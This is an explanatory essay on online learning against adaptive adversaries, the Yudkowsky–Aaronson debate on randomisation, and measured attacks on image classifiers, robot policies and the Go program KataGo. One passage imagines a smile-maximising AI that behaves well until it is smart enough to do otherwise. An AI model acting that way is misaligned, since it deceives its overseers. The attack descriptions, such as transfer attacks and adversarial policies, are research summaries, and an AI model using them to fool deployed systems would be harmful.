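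### When the best expert isn't good enough

Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) describes a gambler who sees how other people bet on a horse race before he bets, and so can use them as advisers. After relatively few races he can do almost as well as the best of them, even if there are a billion, because the bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of advisers. For yes-or-no predictions, Shalev-Shwartz gives a method whose expected regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best adviser, is at most √(0.5 T ln n) for n advisers and T rounds. With a billion advisers and 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 322 mistakes.

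Steinhardt adds that nobody can guarantee good bets unless at least one of the advisers knows something about horses. Suppose Russell's chicken consults sixteen experts, all of which extrapolate from past feedings by slightly different formulas. On the morning the farmer kills the chicken, all sixteen wrongly predict another feeding. The chicken's regret, which is measured against its best expert, is still zero because none of them did better.

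In a comment on Steinhardt's essay, Yudkowsky asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle a self-improving AI that maximises smiles. The AI has always done this by making people happy, but will do something else once it is smart enough. A regret bound guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best available predictor of that AI. A predictor that correctly predicted the change might have the same record as the others until then, so the data before the change would give the learner no basis for favouring it.

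An adversary can also exploit the weights. Suppose it sends a thousand 1s to the learner with the two fixed experts. The expert that always answers 0 then has a weight of (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰. If the adversary next sends a thousand 0s, the learner gets all of them wrong, because each mistake only halves the weight of the expert that always answers 1. The bound still holds, because each expert has also made a thousand mistakes by the end. Littlestone and Warmuth avoid this long run of mistakes by not reducing a weight any further once it falls to a fixed share of the total. If that share is one eighth, the learner makes four mistakes after the switch and then follows the expert that always answers 0.

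### Regret when the opponent reacts

All these comparisons keep the data the same and change only the adviser. That makes sense for rain, which forecasts don't affect, but an adaptive adversary would have chosen different data if the agent had acted differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning against such an adversary.

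They study a learner that finds out only the cost of the action it took. Researchers call such a problem a bandit, after the slot machine. In round t the adversary's cost function fₜ gives a loss between 0 and 1, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far, X₁ to Xₜ. Ordinary regret compares the learner's total expected loss with

the lowest value, over actions y, of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)],

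where E stands for the expected value. In this comparison, the adversary keeps reacting to what the learner really did while the learner somehow plays y in secret. Policy regret compares the learner's loss with

the lowest value, over actions y, of Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

which is what the learner would have lost by playing y from the start, with the adversary reacting to that. Against an oblivious adversary, the two measures are the same.

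Ordinary regret and policy regret can be far apart, as when a farmer wants his chicken to come to the coop. Suppose the chicken loses 0.2 in foraging each day it walks to the coop. If it runs off instead, the farmer withholds feed the next day, and it loses 0.8. Over 100 days, a chicken that always runs off loses 79.2, and one that always comes loses 20. The chicken that runs off has a policy regret of 59.2, the difference between these totals. It has no ordinary regret, because coming to the coop on any one day would have lost it another 0.2 without undoing the punishment for the day before. The chicken that always comes has an ordinary regret of 20, because it could have saved 0.2 each day by running off, and the punishment would not have come until the next day. An algorithm that minimised ordinary regret could therefore learn to run off every day and lose more food. *Policy Regret in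 Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive.

Arora and colleagues first prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Any learner must take some action in the first round with probability p greater than zero. The adversary assigns zero loss in that round. If the learner took that action, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise, the loss stays at zero. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always playing a different action would have given a loss of zero, yet the learner's ordinary regret is zero.

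This adversary needs almost no knowledge of the learner. With two actions, it can pick the forbidden one by tossing a coin, and the learner's policy regret still averages half the number of later rounds. It succeeds because it controls the consequences of the learner's early choice and never lets the learner make up for it.

Arora and colleagues describe another adversary that does run a simulation. It targets EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that keeps a probability for each action and adjusts these after every loss. The adversary repeats EXP3's calculations and sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. The probabilities drift towards equality, so with two actions EXP3 loses about half a point per round. An agent that always played the same action would have lost far less, because the simulated EXP3 would have shifted its probability away from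 that action, and the adversary would then have set a lower loss for it. With two actions, this simulation does about as much damage per round as the coin toss.

The learner's prospects are better if the adversary forgets. An adversary has memory m if its costs depend only on the current action and the m before it. (The farmer with the withheld feed has a memory of one.) Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any bandit algorithm with a good ordinary regret bound. The learner plays each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and then gives the algorithm the average loss for the whole batch. Only the first m rounds of a batch can still reflect earlier actions, so the average mostly shows how the adversary treats someone who keeps playing that action. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret over T rounds is at most

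τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, which comes from the adversary's leftover reactions, but they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With the best batch length, EXP3's policy regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average per round falls towards zero. With two actions, a memory of one and a million rounds, the best batch length is about 47 rounds, and policy regret is at most about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. Over a thousand rounds, the same formula allows about 0.43 per round, which is a very weak guarantee. The bound grows with the length of the adversary's memory, which the learner doesn't need to know.

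### Friendly and hostile environments

An agent that always prepares for the worst gives up what a helpful environment could offer. Jan Leike and colleagues included this problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs. In one environment, the agent looks for a reward in one of three rooms. A friend placed the reward in the first room, a foe placed it in the second, and its location in the third is random. To do well in the foe's room, the agent has to randomise where it looks.

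*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) tested learners against an adaptive opponent that decides which of two identical boxes holds +50 points and which −50. Standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, did poorly because the opponent controlled those rewards. A learner that explicitly modelled the opponent's behaviour did better.

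Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, define friendliness and hostility by how an environment reacts to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities behind its choices. In their simplest example, a machine hides a reward behind one of two arms in each round. By default it chooses arm z with probability Q(z). If it has information about the agent's strategy, it shifts to

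P(z) = Q(z) exp(βU(z))/N,

where U(z) is the average reward the agent's strategy would earn with the reward at z, and N makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive β describes a friendly environment, a negative β a hostile one, and zero an indifferent one. The further β is from zero, the more strongly the environment reacts.

Ortega and Legg compared two agents that each pull both arms about equally often over 1,000 rounds. One tosses a fair coin every time, and the other pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. With the default probabilities they used, 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives these average success rates:

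| Environment | β | Coin-tossing agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% |
| Hostile | −1 | 50% | 28% |
| Very hostile | −2 | 50% | 13% |

Ortega and Legg connect the strength of the reaction to the amount of information the environment uses about the agent. On their measure, the hostile machine departs from its default by about 0.16 bits per round, and the very hostile one by about 0.47. A machine that always put the reward behind the other arm would need about one bit. The hostile machine's 0.16 bits are enough to cut the predictable agent's success rate from 50% to 28%, so in this example a rough idea of the agent's strategy is enough to cause much of the harm that perfect knowledge would.

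An agent's best response depends on whether its environment is friendly, indifferent or hostile. It should be predictable with a friend, so that the friend can help, and should randomise against a foe. In an experiment by Ortega and Legg, an agent chose among four arms, and the arm with the highest average reward also had the least variable rewards. That arm was the best choice when the environment was indifferent, but a more variable arm was better when the environment was friendly enough. In their model, an environment can shift widely spread rewards more easily, so a friend can improve a variable arm more. In another experiment, a hostile environment chose the labels that a simple classifier had to predict. It flipped nearly all of them when the classifier was fixed, but a classifier that randomised slightly made far fewer errors.

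To respond correctly, the agent has to find out what kind of environment it is in. Ortega and Legg suggest two ways. The agent can start with a range of possible values for β and update their probabilities after each round, which requires assuming that the environment's attitude stays the same. It can also check whether the environment's behaviour depends on the agent's strategy even when the action is the same. In the example, when the coin-tossing agent pulls the first arm, the hostile machine has put the reward there 40% of the time, compared with 20% when the predictable agent pulls it. The action is the same in both cases, so the machine must have had some information about the agent's strategy.

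This test detects environments that react to a particular agent, whether or not they will harm it. A trap that works on most animals needs no information about the next one, so it would count as indifferent. Russell's farmer would also count as indifferent if he fed the chicken for a year and then killed it on a date he had chosen in advance, regardless of how the chicken decides whether to come when called.

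## The dispute over whether the adversary must read the agent's mind, from 2008

In the example with sixteen experts, randomising lowered the limit on the weighted majority learner's expected mistakes from about 33.7 to about 19.4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, was suspicious that a random number could improve predictions when it carries no information about the weather or about which expert to trust. His November 2008 essay *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* discusses where the improvement comes from. In the comments, he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about whether it makes sense to plan for an adversary that knows how the agent thinks.

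### What the worst case assumes

Yudkowsky had made his general case against randomness in an earlier essay, *Worse Than Random* (2008). In his example, someone trying to open a lock with 160,000 possible combinations keeps entering 0-0-0-0. Entering random combinations would be better, but only because repeating a failed combination is worse than random. Trying each combination once, in order, is better still. It takes about 80,000 tries on average, compared with 160,000 for random entries that may repeat. Yudkowsky concludes that randomness improves a method only when some step of it was doing worse than random, and that anyone who knows which step can usually fix it without randomness. He makes exceptions for adversaries and for cases where the extra thinking would take more effort than it saves.

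Yudkowsky describes the worst-case environment in the weighted majority proofs as an adversary that can read everything in the learner's mind except the bits labelled random. In his example where the random string is copied, the adversary has those bits too, and the improved limit no longer holds. He infers that the improvement comes from hiding information from the adversary, not from predicting better.

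He also predicted that on real problems, where the environment is rarely an "adversarial telepath", the deterministic version should make fewer mistakes, provided that some of the experts are right more than half the time. For example, if a pack has 70% blue cards and 30% red ones, someone who always predicts blue is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who randomly predicts blue 70% of the time and red the rest is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). A commenter who simulated both versions with independent experts found that the randomised one did worse on average, and that both made far fewer mistakes than their limits allowed. The limits can even exceed the number of rounds. On a later repost, *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a reader took two experts, one right 59 times in 100 rounds and the other always giving the opposite answer. The deterministic limit for that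 case is about 101 mistakes.

Yudkowsky is right that a better worst-case limit doesn't make a better predictor of cards or weather. But the mind-reading adversary is the strongest opponent that the proof covers, and a much weaker one can also do harm by guessing a common habit. Suppose the owner of the lock guesses that thieves count upwards from 0-0-0-0 and sets a combination near the end. The systematic search now takes nearly 160,000 tries, about twice the average of 80,000 for a thief who tries the combinations in a random order without repeats.

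### Aaronson's search problem

Aaronson accepted that a randomised method is a mixture of deterministic ones, so if the probabilities of the possible inputs are fixed, at least one method in the mixture does as well as their average. But he disagreed about problems in which nobody knows those probabilities.

Aaronson's first example compared a deterministic method that is always right with a random one that is right with high probability. Another commenter, Don Geddis, objected that these were different goals. Aaronson then offered a problem in which both methods end with an answer that is certain to be right. A string of n bits contains exactly n/4 ones, all in the same half, and the searcher must find out which half by looking at one bit at a time.

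Each half of the string has n/2 places. If a deterministic search finds only zeros in its first n/4 looks at one half, the remaining n/4 places there could still hold all the ones, so it must look at n/4 + 1 places in one half before it can rule that half out. A deterministic search always looks in the same places when it gets the same answers, so an adversary who knows the order in which it looks can write a string that forces it to look that many times. For n = 1,000, that is 251 queries.

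A search that picks places at random finds a 1 with probability 1/4 on each query, whatever the string. The first 1 answers the question, so the search needs four queries on average. The chance that its first 250 queries all miss is less than one in 10³¹.

Geddis still thought it unfair to compare the deterministic search's worst case with the random search's average. But both figures are for the worst possible string. Aaronson averages only over the searcher's random choices, whose odds the searcher knows, and not over strings, because he doesn't know how likely each string is.

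One commenter pointed out that random search loses its advantage if the ones fall at random within a randomly chosen half, because a fixed search that alternates between the halves then does just as well. The fixed search in fact does slightly better, averaging about 3.5 queries, because it never checks the same half twice in a row. This fits Yudkowsky's view that someone who knows the distribution can beat random choice.

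How much an adversary must know to spoil a fixed search depends on the search. If the search goes straight through the string from the left, the adversary needs to know only where it starts, and can force 251 queries by putting the ones in the right half. The alternating search is harder to spoil. An adversary that knows the first 20 places it will check in the right half can put zeros there and scatter the ones over the rest of that half. The search then takes about 44 queries on average, eleven times as many as random search. To force the maximum of 501, the adversary has to know the first 250 places the search will check in the half that contains the ones.

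Aaronson assumes that the adversary knows the algorithm, because an algorithm is a fixed piece of information that anyone might find out. A commenter gave the practical example of an attacker who knows which open-source program someone is using but not its random seed, which might come from mouse movements. Aaronson added that the searcher can generate the random bits after receiving the input string. The adversary has already fixed the string by then and can't use a copy of the bits, so Yudkowsky's thought experiment with duplicated bits doesn't apply.

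Aaronson called his field "mathematicized paranoia", but said that theorists don't literally believe the environment is hostile. They aren't confident predicting which inputs it will produce, and randomising means they don't have to. Yudkowsky replied that once the agent knows its probability distribution, it should plan for that distribution. He added that any environment too structured to treat as random probably has enough structure to be worth exploiting. Aaronson called this "an enormous 'once'", since a programmer usually has only a vague idea of what inputs a program will get.

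Jacob Steinhardt, who defended regret bounds in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, took Aaronson's side in *The Power of Noise* (2014) and added that programmers build software from parts that should work wherever someone uses them. If a part works well only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, every program that uses it has to meet that condition, which nobody can check by looking at a single input.

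Yudkowsky's advice suits an indifferent environment better than a controlled one, where someone like Russell's farmer may have created the structure the agent exploits.

### Bad inputs that nobody designed

An agent can also run into its worst case without any opponent. Steinhardt credits two commenters on the 2008 essay, Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai, with explaining why this may happen often. De Blanc's example was quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. It picks one item, splits the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and repeats this on each part. A simple version that always picks the first item makes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort 1,000 items in random order. If the items are already in order, it makes 499,500, because each pick shortens the list left to sort by only one item.

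Lists that are already sorted or nearly sorted are common. De Blanc pointed out that quicksort's worst input is simple in any case, because the short description "the slowest input for this program" identifies it. Wei Dai extended the point to other deterministic programs, which are typically short, so their worst inputs also have short descriptions. If the world produces simple things more often than complicated ones, as it would under Solomonoff's weights, it will produce bad inputs more often than a fair coin would.

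Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, had already proved a general result of this kind. They give each input x the weight m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Let T(n) be the longest time that an algorithm takes on any input of length n, let x* be the first input that takes that long, and let aₙ be the total weight of all inputs of length n. Now define a second weighting, P, which gives all of aₙ to x* and nothing to the other inputs of that length. A program can produce rising estimates of P, and m gives every input at least 1/c of the weight that any such weighting gives it, for some constant c. So m(x*) is at least aₙ/c, and

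average time ≥ m(x*)T(n)/aₙ ≥ T(n)/c.

The average time therefore grows as fast as the worst-case time. For quicksort, that means in proportion to n² instead of n log n.

However, the constant can double with each extra bit in the shortest description of P. If that description takes 100 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the average is at least about 10⁻³⁰ of the worst case, which is too small to serve as a practical warning. The result is useful in practice when the bad input is very simple, as a sorted list is.

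Wei Dai thought that randomising was usually the easiest remedy. He argued that a mindless process can trigger a deterministic program's worst case, but only a malicious intelligence could regularly trigger the worst case of a randomised one. Another commenter objected that ordinary random number generators start from a seed of only 16 to 32 bits and so add almost no complexity. But under these weights each added bit halves an input's probability, so an input that is bad for one particular 32-bit seed can be about four billion times less likely than one that is bad for the deterministic program.

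An adversary can slow quicksort down without reading its code, in a black-box attack that uses only the comparisons the program makes. *Killing Quicksort* (2008) describes a method for this that Doug McIlroy published in 1999. Whenever the program compares two items, the adversary decides on the spot which is smaller, and it leaves the order of the other items open for as long as it can. It chooses its answers so that each item the program picks as a pivot is smaller than nearly everything left. When the program finishes, the answers define a fixed list that will slow down the same deterministic program every time. The method also works against a version that picks pivots at random, as long as the adversary can answer while the program runs. But a list saved from that run will probably not slow down a new run with fresh random numbers.

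### A somewhat better opponent

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky accepted that a player of rock-paper-scissors should choose at random against an opponent who is smarter and knows exactly how the player decides. Steinhardt replied that the opponent needs neither advantage. If two people play for a while and one begins to lose on average, that player can stop losing on average by choosing at random. Unless the two are equally good, one of them is always in this position.

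A commenter on Steinhardt's essay answered that anyone who is better than their opponent at rock-paper-scissors is an adversarial superintelligence in that game. Another objected that the phrase makes an everyday situation sound like one that nobody needs to plan for. The second commenter is more persuasive, because the phrase obscures the fact that an adversary's advantage can be large or small. A game of matching pennies shows how much an opponent gains from predicting slightly better than chance.

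The agent guesses a bit, and the adversary sets the bit without seeing the guess. The adversary's best plan is to predict the guess and set the opposite. If its predictions are right a fraction q of the time, the agent is wrong a fraction q of the time. Now let the agent toss a fair coin in a fraction r of the rounds and choose as before in the rest. It is wrong in half of the rounds with a coin, whatever the adversary does, so

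error rate = r/2 + (1 − r)q.

With q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the error rate is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. Over 1,000 rounds, an adversary that predicts with 60% accuracy causes 100 more errors than chance would, and the coin reduces the excess to 50.

| Adversary's accuracy | Agent never tosses | Agent tosses half the time | Agent always tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% wrong | 50% wrong | 50% wrong |
| 60% | 60% wrong | 55% wrong | 50% wrong |
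| 80% | 80% wrong | 65% wrong | 50% wrong |
| 100% | 100% wrong | 75% wrong | 50% wrong |

The agent's error rate exceeds one half by (1 − r)(q − 1/2). This excess rises linearly with the adversary's accuracy, q, as soon as the adversary does better than guessing, and it does not jump when prediction becomes perfect. An adversary that is right 80% of the time does more harm to an agent that never randomises than a perfect predictor does to one that randomises half the time.

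Costs can set a minimum accuracy that the adversary needs, but that minimum can be far below 100%. If the adversary wins one coin each time the agent is wrong and loses 1.2 coins each time the agent is right, it profits once its accuracy passes about 55%.

Steinhardt's losing player also has to notice the losses. Against an adversary with 60% accuracy, the agent will make about 60 errors in 100 rounds. Chance alone produces that many in about 3% of such runs, so by then the agent has good reason to suspect an opponent, and it has lost only about ten extra rounds. If the stakes are equal in every round, that is a small loss. But an adversary that cares about one important round can play badly on purpose until then.

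The straight line relates harm to accuracy, but accuracy doesn't always rise smoothly with knowledge. Most programs that "toss coins" use a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short seed into a long series of random-looking bits. Suppose an agent takes all its guesses from a generator with a 32-bit seed, and the adversary knows the procedure. The adversary can test all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible seeds against the guesses it has seen. Each guess rules out about half of the wrong seeds, so after 42 guesses the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a thousand. The adversary can then make the agent wrong every time. The case for exact simulation is strongest against this kind of agent, because a rough model doesn't help predict its guesses, and even a seed with one wrong bit is typically useless.

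Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the comments on *The Power of Noise*. He wanted to be able to judge a program by the bits it uses, regardless of whether a random process or a formula produced them, unless there is an intelligent adversary. In that case, it matters where the bits came from and whether anyone could have seen them.

### Putting the adversary into the prior

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and picks the action with the best expected result. In matching pennies against an adversary with 60% accuracy, it is wrong 60% of the time if it settles on either guess by its usual reasoning, but 50% of the time if it tosses a coin. This seems to conflict with an argument, which Steinhardt calls "pretty iron-clad", that such an agent never needs a coin. The expected result of tossing a coin between two actions is the average of their expected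 results, so one of the actions must be at least as good as tossing. By that argument, tossing should also be wrong 60% of the time, since that is the average for the two guesses.

The argument fails there because it takes the environment as fixed. Yudkowsky quotes a commenter called Nominull, who stated the condition precisely: the environment must not react to the form of the agent's algorithm, only to its output. An adversary that predicts the agent violates this condition because it responds to the reasoning behind a guess, and choosing the guess with a coin removes that reasoning.

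A Bayesian agent can allow for this by including such adversaries in its prior. Suppose it gives probability a to facing an adversary that predicts it with accuracy q. Otherwise it faces something indifferent, like the pack of cards, and its best guess is wrong 30% of the time. If it always makes its best guess, its expected error rate is

aq + 0.3(1 − a).

Tossing a coin gives an error rate of 0.5 in either case, so the agent should toss when a is greater than 0.2/(q − 0.3). That threshold is about 67% for an adversary with 60% accuracy and about 29% for a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky's advice to exploit the pack is therefore correct for an agent that has good reason to think adversaries are rare, even if some of them can read its mind. An agent that is probably playing against an adversary should toss the coin, even if that adversary predicts poorly.

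This answer requires sensible values for a and q, which requires a model of the adversary. An agent that knows little about who controls its environment may have no basis for choosing them. Epstein (2024) proves in *Game Derandomization* limits on how complex a deterministic player has to be to win against a deterministic environment, with matching pennies among the examples. So some players can win without flipping coins. But each wins because it suits one environment, and an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't tell which player to copy.

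Experience may not supply the missing numbers either. In the comments on *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt imagined that some program produces everything the agent observes. For every such program there is another, not much longer, that behaves identically until the agent's next decision and then penalizes the agent enormously. The agent can't tell the two apart before that decision. A Bayesian agent gives the second program a low prior probability, which Steinhardt thought ignores the problem without solving it. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it is about a million times less likely than the first under Solomonoff's weights. An agent that weighs expected losses would still have to worry about it if the penalty were more than a million times larger than what was otherwise at stake.

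Steinhardt made this point while answering Yudkowsky's question about the AI that makes people smile until it finds a different way to get smiles. He doubted that the question was a good test, since he expected any agent with roughly human intelligence to cope with such changes. Another commenter replied that people often make mistakes when the context changes. Steinhardt nevertheless sketched a solution in which the learner can also ask its programmers, for a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. If it could put an upper limit on the possible regret of its other actions, it would ask whenever that limit was higher than the penalty and otherwise act on its own. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how to compute such limits. The sketch also requires that the adversary not control the answers the learner receives.

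## Attacks on image classifiers and game players, from 2013

Yudkowsky and Aaronson argued from proofs and thought experiments. Since 2013, researchers have measured how often attacks on trained neural networks succeed, varying what the attacker can see.

### Changes too small to see

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel in a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". It learns from labelled pictures and will use any pattern in the pixels that predicts the labels, including the outline of an ear or a faint texture that no person would notice. Its inductive assumption is that these patterns will keep predicting the same labels. They do in ordinary pictures, but someone who can edit a picture can change the texture while the picture still shows a cat.

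Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they had used an image classifier's internals to search for the smallest edit to a picture that would change the classifier's answer. The edited pictures looked the same to people as the originals. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

A very simple classifier shows how tiny changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each pixel's brightness xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and labels the image "cat" if the total, Σ wᵢxᵢ, is positive. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, increases the total by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With 10,000 pixels and weights that all have size w, the increase is 10,000εw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about √10,000 × εw, or 100εw, which is a hundredth as much.

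An attacker with only a rough model can use the same method. If it guesses the sign of each weight correctly 60% of the time, it pushes 6,000 pixels the right way and 4,000 the wrong way, for a net increase of 2,000εw. That is a fifth of the increase possible with perfect knowledge, but still twenty times the effect of noise. Real networks are more complicated, though one proposed explanation of adversarial examples is that networks behave roughly linearly.

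### Attacking one network to fool another

Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others. According to *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), this can happen even if the networks have different architectures and learned from separate sets of pictures. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an attacker who relies on transfer needs no access to the target's structure, parameters or training data.

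Nicolas Papernot and colleagues turned transfer into a practical black-box attack in 2016. The attacker sends pictures to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute network to give the same labels. The attacker then uses the substitute's internals to make adversarial examples and sends them to the target. In their tests, a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84% of the altered pictures, and classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96% and 89%.

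A substitute models the agent without simulating it, and it can be a different kind of program. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes how adversarial examples transfer between models that use quite different learning methods.

The survey also reports that attacks meant only to cause a wrong answer transfer easily between models of the same kind, but attacks meant to cause a particular wrong answer usually don't produce that answer on the second model. A large study that the survey cites found that these targeted attacks did not transfer at all between different network architectures. As with the chicken and the investor, steering an agent took more knowledge of it than making it fail.

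To explain why another network would share the weakness, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit "non-robust features", patterns that predict the labels but that a tiny change can reverse. They tested this on a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly, so that an existing network assigned it to the next class on the list, and then gave it that class as its label. To a person, every picture now had the wrong label. A new network trained only on these pictures still labelled about 44% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Learning from the visible shapes would have made it wrong every time, so it must have learned from the invisible changes.

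On this account, two networks share a weakness because they have found the same fragile patterns in similar data, so knowing about the data matters more to an attacker than knowing about either network. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples (2017)* gives this idea some support. It reports a 25-dimensional space of changes that fooled both of two networks trained on handwritten digits. But on a specially modified set of digits, attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. Accurate, fragile models therefore don't always share their weaknesses, and an attack developed on a substitute model may fail against the target.

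*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) still listed image classifiers, along with Go programs and language models, among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs.

### Opponents that can only play

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes attacks that altered the screen images reaching programs that played four Atari games. All the programs were vulnerable, though some training methods made them more resistant. Most adversaries, however, can't edit what an agent sees. A driver who wants to confuse a self-driving car, for example, can't alter its camera images and can only move in ways that the camera will record.

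In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave their adversaries only this kind of influence. They used simulated games between two humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The agents under attack, called victims, had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps.

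The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim, and its training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victim's policy stayed fixed throughout, so the adversary could treat it as part of the environment. The adversary could see the victim's movements but not its internals. It received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, and it adjusted its behaviour to win more often. This training did not require it to predict the victim.

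The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never learned to stand up or block. The runner, which could see where its opponent's joints were, stumbled without being touched. The adversary won 86% of the games, while an ordinary blocker won 47%.

To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues blinded it to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

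| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse against an ordinary blocker when it could not see the blocker, whereas being unable to see the adversary almost completely protected it. An ideal Bayesian agent never expects more information to make it do worse, but this runner had learned to use information about its opponent in a way the opponent could exploit.

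The adversary must have found particular positions that upset the runner, because blockers that merely behaved strangely, by moving at random or lying limp, won less than 1% of the time. The adversary seems to have done better when it had more positions to choose from. In sumo wrestling, where falling over meant losing, it could only kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim, which fell over trying to tackle it, in 88% of games, but beat two others in only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse still with four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24.

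More training helped the runner only against the adversary it trained with. That adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but a new one trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first originally had. It won in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign, since contortions alone no longer defeated the runner.

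### A search that asks the victim for its next move

Those robots played worse than people would, so a stronger agent might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a completely surrounded group of stones comes off the board.

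KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses these suggestions and estimates to explore how the game might continue. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions examined before each move. KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits it is better than any human.

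The adversary had what they call gray-box access. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights inside. A Go program normally assumes in its search that the opponent thinks as it does. Wang and colleagues changed this:

1. At its own turns in the search, the adversary considers moves that its own network suggests.
2. At the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and picks a reply according to the probabilities that the network gives.
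3. After 600 visits, it plays the move that the search favours.

This is only a rough model of a victim that searches, because it assumes the victim plays its network's first suggestions. A second version runs the victim's entire search at each of the victim's turns, which makes it close to a simulation in the strict sense but multiplies the computation by the number of visits the victim uses.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It left a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing them. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, that territory didn't count. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Just before losing, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

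A better model of the victim made a large difference when KataGo searched with 8 visits. The adversary won 15% of games with the rough model and 88% with the full one. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the full model.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost every game against this version. They trained a second adversary, first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones with more search. It exploits a different weakness: it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network badly misjudges whether a ring is in danger. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture, when it is too late to respond.

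This adversary also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it takes far too long to be a practical defence. With ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home equipment.

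The adversary isn't good at Go, and loses even to human amateurs. Searching beyond 600 visits gave it no advantage. An earlier version did better with the full model of the victim than with the rough one, but the full model didn't improve the finished version against victims with up to 128 visits. Testing it properly against victims with more visits would have taken too much compute, although Wang and colleagues saw signs that it might help against victims that search a lot. As the adversary found a more reliable weakness, it depended less on predicting exactly what KataGo would do.

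### Finding a weakness and using it

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to play the ring strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

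To beat KataGo, it was enough for Pelrine to know that it misjudges rings and how to get it to build one. He did not need to run its network during these games or know which move it would play next. The same idea worked against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people later used it to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The trained adversary did much worse on unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even those win rates are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Its search still predicted its opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo, whereas Pelrine could adapt when an opponent did something unexpected. Nobody tested the human and computer attacks under matched conditions, so the comparison is rough, but a general idea of the weakness seems to have transferred better here than a detailed model of one program.

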